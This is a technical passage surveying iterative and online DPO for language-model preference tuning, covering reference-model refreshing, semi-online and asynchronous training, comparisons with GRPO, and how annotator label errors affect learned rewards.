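The average reward was 0.27 for the SFT model, 2.15 for offline DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. On prompts from a different dataset, the gap between offline and iterative DPO was wider, at 1.71 to 2.46. The same reward model supplied the labels and the scores, which inflates the results for both methods. GPT-4, used as an independent judge, preferred the iterative model on 42 of 100 prompts and the offline model on 13, with 45 ties. The iterative model's average response length also grew from 161 in the first round to 263 in the third, and many reward models score longer responses higher. But offline DPO's responses averaged 241, so length can explain little of the gap between the two.

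The most useful result is that each round's policies achieved higher reward than the previous round's at the same KL divergence from the initial model. The later rounds therefore produced better policies, rather than simply moving further from that model.

Xiong and colleagues repeated the loop with a 7-billion-parameter model, using eight samples per prompt and all past data in every round. The model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose each round, passed that of offline DPO in the second and reached 24.2% after the third. The uncorrected score was 30.5%, so a fair part of the apparent gain came from longer answers.

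*RLHF Workflow* turned this into a reproducible recipe with public models, data and code. Dong and colleagues could not afford human labels, so they trained two substitute annotators from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a broad mixture of open preference datasets. One scores each response separately, and the other compares the two and predicts the winner. The second was much better at judging reasoning, with 94.7% accuracy against 86.4%, and about equal on ordinary chat. Each round adds newly labelled comparisons to a pool and trains on the whole pool. The finished model did well on several chat benchmarks, but the recipe's main contribution was to make the loop accessible outside large companies.

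Their case for fresh data rests on a result from Anthropic's earlier RLHF runs. On average, the trained policy gave responses more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times the probability that the initial model gave them. Over a 300-token response, that is only about 9% more probability per token, so the text need not look very different. But a dataset sampled from the initial model would be unlikely to contain many such responses.

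### Iterative reasoning preference optimization

Early iterative methods worked well on general chat but did little for reasoning and sometimes made it worse. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) got much larger reasoning gains by using known answers to label the preference pairs and adding a term to the loss.

Their main experiment used GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems with about 7,500 training problems. In each round, Llama-2-70B-Chat wrote 30 step-by-step solutions to every problem. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the one in the dataset, whatever its reasoning. They added the human-written solution to the correct ones so that every problem had at least one. They then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, ten pairs per problem, which left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round after filtering. Each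 round reused the same problems, dropped the previous round's pairs and continued training from the last checkpoint, which also became the reference model.

The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen solution in tokens, and $\alpha = 1$ in all the experiments. The second term is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss used in ordinary fine-tuning. It counters DPO's tendency to let both responses become less likely.

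For the earlier pair, with a margin of 0.3 at $\beta = 0.1$, DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weights of 0.043. If the chosen response has 100 tokens, the NLL term adds 0.01 to its weight, making it 0.053. This addition is small, but it stays constant as the margin grows, while the DPO weight shrinks.

| Model | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
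|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| With NLL, round 1 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| With NLL, round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| With NLL, round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
| With NLL, round 4 | 81.6% | not run | not run |

The method also improved results on ARC-Challenge, even though its science questions are multiple-choice, so a model can guess correctly and put bad reasoning in the chosen group. Taking the most common answer from 32 samples raised the final model's GSM8K score to 88.7%, but it also raised the starting model's score to 70.7%.

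The NLL term improved GSM8K accuracy more than all the later rounds combined. Plain DPO on the first round's pairs did slightly worse than fine-tuning on the human-written solutions, which reached 63.5%. The log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during plain DPO but rose when the NLL term was added. Fine-tuning only on the model's own correct solutions also fell short, reaching 65.2%, and it raised the probability of incorrect solutions along with correct ones.

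The NLL term does not always help. *Building Math Agents* reports that adding it to a multi-turn version of iterative DPO lowered performance. The reason is unclear because the models and tasks differ, but it seems best to test the term for each setup.

Pang and colleagues also tested whether the second round helped only because it supplied more pairs. Doubling the number of pairs in round one raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. This is good evidence for generating new pairs for the second round, but the two-round model may also have trained for longer. Each round lasted at most 5,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 80,000 pairs. If that limit also applied to the doubled dataset, training ended before the model had seen all of it, while the two rounds together had up to twice as many steps.

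The gains shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5. Reusing the prompts is one likely cause, because a model that solves nearly all its training problems produces few incorrect solutions to learn from. On ARC-Challenge, the number of preference pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000. Pang and colleagues made the sampling more random in the later rounds, hoping to produce more mistakes, but this can only delay the shortage.

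### Two uses from 2026

Iterative DPO remains convenient for specialised tasks that have an automatic score. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it in *SAEExplainer* to train a model that describes the internal features of other language models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to some pattern in text. The explainer receives one feature as a vector and writes a description of what activates it.

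He et al. first trained the explainer with SFT on descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public interpretability platform. For each new feature, the explainer wrote several candidate descriptions, and a second model wrote texts to fit each one. A description's score was the feature's strongest activation on those texts. The highest-scoring description became the chosen response. The rejected response was normally the best of the candidates that scored clearly lower, which makes the comparison harder than pairing the best with the worst. After one round of DPO, the improved explainer wrote the candidates for a second round and was also that round's reference model.

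At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, texts written from the final explainer's descriptions activated the right feature 46.1% of the time, compared with 40.0% for descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21.0% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions, the kind the explainer first learned to imitate. Some advantage was expected because this measure is similar to the score used in training, but the explainer also led on most of the other measures. The comparison measures the combined effect of SFT and both rounds of DPO, so it does not show how much the second round added.

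*LegalDrill* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) extends this idea. In each round, a small student model answers legal questions and a stronger model diagnoses its mistakes. A teacher model then writes both responses in the pair, one reproducing a typical mistake and one correcting it. Training keeps only the pairs that mislead the student, measured by how much more confident the student is in the flawed response than in the corrected one.

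The student's weaknesses therefore influence the training data, but the student never trains on its own text. With Qwen3-30B as the teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter student improved from 47% to 85% on questions about privacy policies. With GPT-4o as the teacher, it reached only 60%, and GPT-4o scored 67% on the same task. When a teacher writes all the responses, its weaknesses can limit how much the student improves in further rounds.

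### What refreshing the reference model does

Iterative RPO, SAEExplainer and LegalDrill reset the reference model in every round, whereas Xiong and colleagues kept theirs fixed at the initial model. This choice changes the policy that the rounds lead to.

Suppose that the annotator's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same rewards $r$ in every round, and that each round reaches the exact optimum. With a fixed reference $\pi_0$, every round has the same optimum, the closed-form policy proportional to $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$. More rounds can bring a real policy closer to this optimum, but they cannot move it. If each round instead uses the previous policy as its reference, then $\pi_t \propto \pi_{t-1}\exp(r/\beta)$. Substituting the same expression for $\pi_{t-1}$, and so on back to the start, gives

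$$\pi_T(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/T}\right)$$

A single round with $\beta/T$ in place of $\beta$ would produce the same policy. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.3$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0. The better one starts with probability 0.1, and $\beta = 0.5$. Each round with a refreshed reference multiplies its odds by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. The last column gives the value of the original RLHF objective.

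| Round | Better response, fixed reference | Better response, refreshed reference | KL from initial model, refreshed | Original objective, refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.858 | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.451 | 0.978 | 2.15 | −0.10 |

The difference comes from the labels, in which a reward advantage of 1 means that the better response wins 73% of comparisons. After round one, the implicit rewards also differ by 1, so the policy already predicts 73% and further training with a fixed reference would not change it. Resetting the reference returns the implicit rewards to zero and the prediction to 50%, so training on the same labels moves the policy by the same amount again.

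After three rounds, the refreshed policy scores worse on the original objective than the untrained model. Whether this matters depends on what the KL penalty is for. If staying near the initial model is valuable because it preserves variety or general ability, it does matter, since refreshing the reference lets the policy move a little further away each round. If the penalty is only there to keep the policy where the labels are reliable, the policy can reasonably move further once its own responses have been labelled. Xiong and colleagues note that repeatedly resetting the reference resembles maximising the reward without any KL penalty.

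Refreshing the reference also compounds the annotator's errors. If a reward model consistently overrates a poor response by 0.3, each refreshed round at $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies that response's odds by 1.8, or about 6 over three rounds. With a fixed reference, the factor stays at 1.8. Compounding errors are one way that many rounds of training can lead to oscillation and collapse.

The derivation doesn't fully describe real training, which stops before the optimum, and the NLL term in Iterative RPO changes that optimum. The labels may also be deterministic, as they are when a program checks answers. In that case, even a fixed reference provides no natural stopping point, which is the problem that motivated IPO, and how far the policy moves depends mostly on the number of training steps.

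Still, the result suggests comparing $T$ rounds at $\beta$ with a single round at $\beta/T$ as a control in any experiment that refreshes the reference. Pang and colleagues came close to this when they tried $\beta = 0.05$, the single-round equivalent of two rounds at 0.1, but they settled on 0.1. Weaker regularisation alone therefore probably does not explain their second-round gain.

### Taking smaller steps

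Refreshing the reference model each round need not take the final policy further from the initial model than a single round would. The final policy depends on the sum of $1/\beta$ over the rounds, so three rounds at $\beta = 1.5$ have the same optimum as one at 0.5. In the example, the probability of the better response would rise from 0.1 to 0.178, 0.297 and finally 0.451. Spreading the change over several rounds improves coverage, because each round has to learn only a small change from responses that already resemble its target.

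Xiong and colleagues tested this idea with rejection sampling, which draws candidates from one distribution and discards most of them so that the rest follow another. Going directly from the initial model to the ideal policy, with a reward gap of 1 and a coefficient of 0.1, keeps only about 0.004% of candidates. Using 11 steps, each starting from the distribution reached by the last, raises this to about 40% per step. DPO on the resulting responses achieved a reward of 2.59, compared with 2.25 for the one-step version. Neither method collected new labels from the simulated human, so the improvement came from approaching the same target gradually.

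Stepwise DPO (sDPO) changes the reference model without collecting new responses. It divides an existing dataset into parts and trains on each in turn, using the resulting model as the reference for the next. If every part reflects the same rewards, the derivation applies unchanged, and training on $T$ parts has the same ideal policy as one pass at $\beta/T$. An improvement from sDPO is therefore not evidence that fresh data helps, and sDPO should be compared with a single pass at a lower $\beta$.

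Trust Region DPO, from Gorbatovski and colleagues (2024), also uses offline data but updates the reference during training. It either copies the policy into the reference at regular intervals or moves the reference's weights a fraction $a$ of the way towards the policy's. For the linear softmax policies in Kim and colleagues' analysis, averaging weights is the same as averaging log-odds. If the policy reaches its optimum between updates, then after $n$ updates it is proportional to $\pi_0\exp\big((1+an)\,r/\beta\big)$. Partial updates therefore slow the drift from the initial model but do not stop it. With $a = 0.5$, the better response in the example has probability 0.858 after two updates, compared with 0.978 under full copying.

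BPO uses the model that generated the current pairs as its reference. Xu and colleagues (not the group that introduced iterative DPO) argue that the trust region, the neighbourhood within which training can safely move the policy, should be centred on that model. Their paper lists Iterative RPO among the methods with a fixed reference, but Iterative RPO's loss, as Pang and colleagues define it, uses the previous round's model, which also generated the pairs. Iterative RPO therefore already follows BPO's rule, though its rounds are long.

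Each run in the BPO experiments trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same total number of pairs. A reward model labelled the pairs and also judged the results against human-written references.

| Method | Summarisation | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| BPO, two rounds | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| Online DPO, fixed reference | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| BPO, refreshed at every step | 89.5% | 93.5% |

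With only two rounds, BPO clearly beat offline DPO and roughly matched online DPO with a fixed reference. This matters when people do the labelling, because a second round is far easier to organise than labelling at every step.

The last row is harder to interpret. When the reference is a copy of the current policy at every step, both implicit rewards are zero at every update. The sigmoid in the DPO gradient is then always 1/2, and the gradient reduces to

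$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

The KL penalty is gone, and $\beta$ only scales the step size. Only the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the policy moves, which may be why Xu and colleagues found frequent refreshing unstable. They stabilised it by training five sets of low-rank adapters (small trainable additions to a frozen model) and then merging them.

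They also gave online DPO a stronger fixed reference model, and BPO still outperformed it, so the quality of the reference does not explain the gain. But every run used $\beta = 0.1$, and a fixed reference continues to restrain the policy however good it is. A comparison with online DPO at a much lower $\beta$ would show how much of the 12-point advantage on summarisation comes from BPO's choice of reference and how much from the missing penalty. An independent judge would also help, because a policy optimised against a reward model with little restraint should do well when the same model grades it. Fixed references have their own problems, including a collapse in response length in some online runs.

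## Online DPO: new pairs at every step

Online DPO shortens each round of iterative DPO to a single training step. The model answers a batch of prompts, an annotator immediately compares the answers, and the model takes one gradient step before answering the next batch.

### The online loop

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, introduced this procedure as online AI feedback (OAIF). Each step goes as follows:

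1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses from the current policy.
2. Ask a separate language model which response is better. Guo and colleagues ask twice, with the responses in both orders, and average the scores, because the order can bias the judgement.
3. Take one gradient step on the DPO loss for that pair, with the SFT model as a fixed reference.
4. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

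In practice, each step covers a batch of prompts, 128 in their experiments.

In offline DPO, the parameters $\theta$ affect only the loss. Here they also affect which responses the policy samples, so the exact gradient of the expected loss $\ell_\theta$ has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell_\theta] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_1|x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2|x)\big)\Big]$$

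OAIF keeps only the first part. It treats each labelled pair as though it came from a stored dataset and does not differentiate through the sampling or the labelling. Guo and colleagues present this as a practical choice, but the second part would probably do harm anyway. It trains the policy to avoid pairs with a high loss, and the easiest way to do that is to write pairs that are easy to rank. Two equally good answers with equal implicit rewards have a loss of 0.693, while a good answer paired with an obviously terrible one can have a loss near zero.

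The main drawback of online DPO is the amount of labelling it needs. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 steps, or some 256,000 samples, to visibly change the model's behaviour. People cannot label at that rate, so online DPO nearly always uses an automatic annotator.

### OAIF against offline DPO and RLHF

Most of the OAIF experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, as the policy and the much larger PaLM 2-L as the annotator. Offline DPO trained on existing human preferences. Human raters compared online and offline DPO on summarisation and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, scoring quality from 1 to 5.

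| Task | Online DPO wins | Tie | Offline DPO wins | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

In a four-way comparison of summaries, raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6%, and RLAIF (RLHF with AI feedback in place of human labels) 3%. The remaining 26% were ties. Online training also helped IPO and SLiC, a related method with a hinge loss. Raters preferred the online versions 65% and 71% of the time, respectively.

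Online DPO produced longer responses, which raters often favour, but it still scored higher when Guo and colleagues compared summaries of similar length. The annotator is a more serious confounder, because much of OAIF's advantage on summarisation came from using a strong one. When PaLM 2-XS, which was no larger than the policy, labelled the pairs, an automatic judge preferred online DPO to offline DPO on only 35.8% of summaries. The figure was 46.7% with the mid-sized PaLM 2-S and 82.1% with PaLM 2-L. Human raters saw less of a difference with PaLM 2-XS, scoring online DPO 3.41 and offline DPO 3.46.

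Labels from a weaker model can sometimes improve a stronger one. On helpfulness, PaLM 2-S trained on labels from the smaller PaLM 2-XS beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the gap in difficulty between judging responses and writing them, which Swamy and colleagues later studied.

Using a prompted model as the annotator also makes the preference criteria easy to change. When Guo and colleagues prompted the annotator to prefer helpful and very short answers, the trained model's average answer length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Its human quality score also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26, just above the SFT model's 3.19.

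### From offline to online with the same annotator

OAIF changed both the source of the labels and how recently the responses were generated. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta kept the annotator the same and varied only $s$, the number of steps between updates to the generator. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two kinds of task.

For maths, a program compared each final answer with a reference answer. Each pair used a random correct response as the chosen one and a random incorrect response as the rejected one. Training skipped any prompt whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. The table shows accuracy on three test sets.

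| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

For chat, they used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and, for each prompt, paired the response that a reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark.

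| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

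Nearly all the benefit comes from refreshing the generator, even if infrequently. On maths, refreshing it every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing it at every step, and the standard errors on Math500 (about 1.2 points) are too large to rank the semi-online and online methods. On chat, online DPO beat offline DPO by about 27 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on Arena-Hard, averaged over the two judges. The only sign that a stale generator hurt performance is the $s=10$ run's score on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, which was 43.0, 7 points below online DPO.

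On Arena-Hard, online DPO scores 5 points higher than GRPO when GPT-4-1106 is the judge, but 4 points lower when GPT-4o is the judge. These scores are therefore not a sound basis for choosing between the two methods.

The chat results test the effect of fresh responses more cleanly than the maths results, because every DPO run on chat used the same fixed reference and $\beta=0.01$. On maths, the semi-online and online runs updated the reference along with the generator, while the offline run kept its reference fixed. Some of the gap between them on maths could therefore come from a looser KL penalty.

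A value of $s$ that is safe in one setup can be unsafe in another. Lanchantin and colleagues found $s=100$ too unstable for chat. Their chat runs used 32 prompts per step from a set of only 1,000, so 100 steps cover every prompt about three times between refreshes. In the maths runs, 100 steps cover 6,400 prompts from a pool of more than 250,000.

### Training on maths and chat together

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether online DPO could improve both skills in one model. Here AlpacaEval uses GPT-4o as judge.

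| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 32.0 |
| Maths only | 58.7% | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 62.8 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7% | 71.9 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3% | 78.8 |
| Both in every batch | 57.3% | 65.6 |

Whenever chat training came last, it destroyed maths ability. Mixing chat and maths prompts in each batch preserved almost all the maths gain. This is an easy form of multi-objective training because each prompt is judged on either correctness or the reward model's score, so no pair has to balance the two.

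The higher chat scores after combined training are harder to interpret. The chat-only run used 1,000 chat prompts, while the mixed run used 50,000 and the maths-then-chat run used 100,000. But the chat-then-maths run improved from 62.8 to 71.9 with no new chat prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect this is because the chat benchmarks include maths and coding questions.

### Keeping online training stable

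With a fixed reference, online DPO on maths sometimes collapsed to very short responses, and its validation reward fell. Early in training, the model's shorter solutions were more often correct than its longer ones, so the preference pairs tended to favour short responses. In an unstable run, the model could keep shortening its responses until they were too short to be useful. Faster training raised the risk of collapse. Refreshing the reference helped prevent it, and response length then grew gradually. This is a little surprising, because a fixed reference should constrain the policy more.

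On chat tasks, the policy instead wrote longer and longer responses, because the reward model scored long responses higher. To counter this, Lanchantin and colleagues divided the reward by length when choosing which checkpoint to keep, but that doesn't remove the incentive to write long responses during training.

Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, also fell sharply on maths under both DPO and GRPO. When it is low, repeated samples look alike. Offline DPO showed no such fall, but the measurement used responses from its frozen generator and could not have detected one. Entropy fell less in chat runs. Adding an entropy bonus to the loss, at four strengths, did not reliably keep entropy stable.

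DPO runs also sometimes diverged suddenly, though less often with a larger epsilon in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by an estimate of the gradient's typical size plus epsilon. With epsilon at $10^{-8}$, a parameter with a steady gradient of $10^{-5}$ moves about as far as one with a gradient of $10^{-3}$. With epsilon at $10^{-4}$, the value used for maths, the first parameter moves only a tenth as far as the second, so tiny, noisy gradients no longer produce full-sized steps. Training converges more slowly, but a higher learning rate or a looser limit on gradient size can compensate.

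Adding an NLL term to the loss did not improve results on maths, though it had helped Pang and colleagues a lot. This is probably because the log-probability of chosen responses did not fall much in these runs. GroupDPO, which averages the DPO loss over every pairing of a correct response with an incorrect one, also brought no benefit on maths, with or without the GRPO loss added.

### What a larger $s$ buys

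The attraction of a larger $s$ is that generation and training can run at the same time. Suppose that generating a batch takes 30 seconds and training on it takes 40, on separate machines. In fully online training, each step takes 70 seconds, because the trainer waits for the responses and the generator waits for the new weights. With semi-online training, the generator can work ahead until the next refresh. The average time per step is then

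$$\max(t_{\text{gen}},\,t_{\text{train}}) + \frac{\min(t_{\text{gen}},\,t_{\text{train}})}{s}$$

which is 43 seconds at $s=10$ and 40.3 seconds at $s=100$. Most of the saving comes early, so there is little reason to accept very stale responses for the rest. A larger $s$ does have another advantage when generation is the bottleneck. All the prompts for an interval are available at once, so any number of machines can answer them in parallel, and one unusually long response need not delay every step. Lanchantin and colleagues describe these benefits but report no timings.

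*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) overlaps the two jobs differently, by having the generator write the next batch with the weights it already has while the trainer updates on the current one. Every response is therefore one update old when the trainer uses it. If generation and training take equally long, neither waits for the other. In the example, each step would take 40 seconds, though the generator needs new weights after every update.

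Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B chatbot with online DPO both synchronously and asynchronously. Both versions won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, but the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% in 129 minutes asynchronously and 52.2% in 218 minutes synchronously. The asynchronous run took 41% less time, which they report as a 68% increase in speed.

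In the summarisation experiments, the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained 25% faster asynchronously, but part of that speedup came from software, because the asynchronous run generated text with vLLM, a library built for fast generation, while the synchronous run used a much slower training library. The chatbot comparison is fairer because both versions used vLLM.

If the generator is still idle part of the time, it can generate four responses per prompt instead of two, and DPO can train on the best and worst. On summarisation, this doubled the reward gap within pairs and let Noukhovitch and colleagues halve the training steps. Training was 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training and reached the same win rate, but at a higher KL divergence. If the trainer is idle instead, it can take several steps on each batch. For the same number of samples, this raised the smaller models' win rate but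 also increased the KL divergence.

### How much staleness online DPO tolerates

Noukhovitch and colleagues also measured how quickly training degrades as responses get older. They generated $N$ batches at once and then took $N$ updates, so $N$ is equivalent to $s$. The policy was a 410-million-parameter model trained on summarisation for 256 steps, so at $N=64$ they generated new data only once every quarter of the run. A separate 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the results.

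PPO did best when fully on-policy, but it lost much of its performance as $N$ grew. RLOO, a simpler reinforcement-learning method that compares a response's reward with those of other samples, also lost much of its performance. Online DPO lost far less and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at $N=64$. Imitating the better of two sampled responses did not tolerate large $N$ as well, which suggests that Online DPO's tolerance comes from DPO's contrast between good and bad responses.

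Staleness hurt larger policies less. At 2.8 billion parameters, even the $N=64$ run finished close to the best result, but using a larger reward model did not have this effect. The result for larger policies may help explain how Lanchantin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model could learn maths with $s=100$. It is also consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that lightly shuffling the data from an online run did no harm.

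Reinforcement-learning methods often correct for old responses by weighting each one by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. These weights can become extreme for long responses. If the current policy raises the probability of each of 1,000 tokens by 1%, the weight for the whole response is about 21,000. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that a few responses with extreme weights can dominate an update in GRPO and in REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. DPO doesn't use these weights, so although old responses make its pairs less relevant to the current policy, a single response cannot dominate an update in this way.

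DPO's advantage in training on older responses may not last. Huang and colleagues kept training stable with responses up to 128 steps old by lowering the learning rate when a few responses dominate and using a baseline that reduces noise. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) instead uses a loss designed for off-policy data, and reports better speed and performance than online DPO on tasks including maths and preference tuning.

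### One DPO step and one GRPO step

Online DPO and GRPO both begin by sampling several responses to a prompt and scoring them. DPO then trains on one correct and one incorrect response and discards the rest, while GRPO trains on all of them. GRPO gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) points out that every token in a response receives the same advantage, so GRPO does not separate the wrong steps of a solution from the correct ones. Standard DPO has the same limitation because its loss uses only the probability of the whole response.

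The two updates are more alike than their losses suggest. Write $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ for the average gradients of $\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ over the correct and incorrect responses. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping (GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy), the GRPO update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big)$$

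DPO also moves along the gradient of a correct response minus that of an incorrect one. The two methods differ in the positive weights they give these differences, and these weights determine which prompts have the most influence.

If DPO refreshes its reference at every step, its weight is always $\beta/2$, so every prompt with a mixture of right and wrong answers counts equally. GRPO gives less weight to groups with a more uneven split. With eight samples, its weight is 0.50 when four are correct and 0.33 when one is. Lanchantin and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation, which changes the weight to $mn/K^2$, or 0.25 and 0.11 in the same two cases. In their GRPO run, a problem solved once in eight attempts had less than half the weight of one solved four times. Their online DPO run weighted both equally and reached about the same accuracy, so the difference seems not to have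 mattered much.

The same algebra may explain why GroupDPO brought no gain. When the reference matches the policy, a random correct–incorrect pair has the same expected gradient as the average over all such pairs, so using every pair only reduces noise.

With a fixed reference, DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, which limits how far the policy moves. GRPO's advantages don't impose an equivalent limit, and it relies on a separate KL penalty.

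Like DPO, GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose responses are all right or all wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) attributes all of GRPO's signal to disagreement within the group. Large groups may therefore help mostly because they are more likely to contain a disagreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in *It Takes Two*, GRPO with two responses per prompt matched GRPO with 16. With two responses, GRPO makes essentially the same comparison as DPO.

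As in iterative DPO, hard prompts need more samples. At a 5% success rate, two samples include both a success and a failure 9.5% of the time, compared with 56% for 16 samples. But splitting those 16 samples across eight prompts, two each, would yield 0.76 usable pairs on average. Small groups are therefore less wasteful than they first appear, provided there are plenty of prompts. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs, GRPO's Math500 score rose from 55.7% with four samples to 58.1% with eight, then levelled off at 57.6% with twelve.

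The methods differ more when rewards are scores. Suppose a reward model gives four responses 9, 6, 5 and 4. DPO trains on the first and last. GRPO's advantages are about 1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1, so it strongly reinforces the first response and does not reinforce the second. If the first response had scored only 6.1, DPO would make exactly the same update, while GRPO would reinforce the first two almost equally, with advantages of about 0.97 and 0.85.

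In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that binary preferences waste this information. They weight ordinary fine-tuning by AI-generated scores instead, and report better results than both OAIF and online RLHF. But in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, online DPO scored higher on three of the four measures than GRPO, which used the full scores. The extra detail is useful only if the reward model's score differences are accurate. If the model overrates long answers, that error will also distort the size of the advantages.

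Online DPO computes gradients for only two responses per prompt, which saves memory even when it generates as many responses as GRPO. Groups also cause delays in asynchronous training, because GRPO cannot update until every response in the group is complete. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this wait makes the data staler. Online DPO with two samples waits only for the slower one, but it loses that advantage if it picks its pair from a larger group.

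## Who labels the new pairs

Iterative and online DPO need labels for new responses. These labels can come from a person, a trained reward model, a language-model judge, an automatic verifier or the policy itself. These sources differ in cost and in what they can judge. Over many rounds, it also matters whether their mistakes are random or systematic.

### What wrong labels do to the target

Suppose people prefer one response to another 90% of the time, but the annotator flips 20% of the labels at random. The better response then wins $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$ of the labelled comparisons. DPO fits the labels it receives, so it learns a reward gap of $\ln(0.74/0.26)=1.05$, less than half the true gap of $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$.

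As long as the annotator flips fewer than half the labels, the better response stays ahead, so the policy moves in the right direction but not as far as it should. More labels don't fix this, because the estimate settles at 0.74 however many there are. With 20% flips, a unanimous preference looks like an 80% one, which limits every learned gap to 1.39. A little random error can be useful, since perfectly consistent labels push DPO's reward gap towards infinity.

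Systematic errors are worse. For example, a judge might add 1 to the reward of the longer response. If the shorter response is better by 0.5, it should win 62% of comparisons, but with this judge the longer one wins 62%. More labels only make the model fit the wrong ranking more closely, and refreshing the reference model compounds the mistake in every round.

### People and trained reward models

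People can judge anything they understand, including tasks with no checkable answer, but they are too slow to label every step of an online run, and few of them are experts. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), training directly on an expert's scores took up to about 100,000 graded samples per task, far more than a small group of specialists could read.

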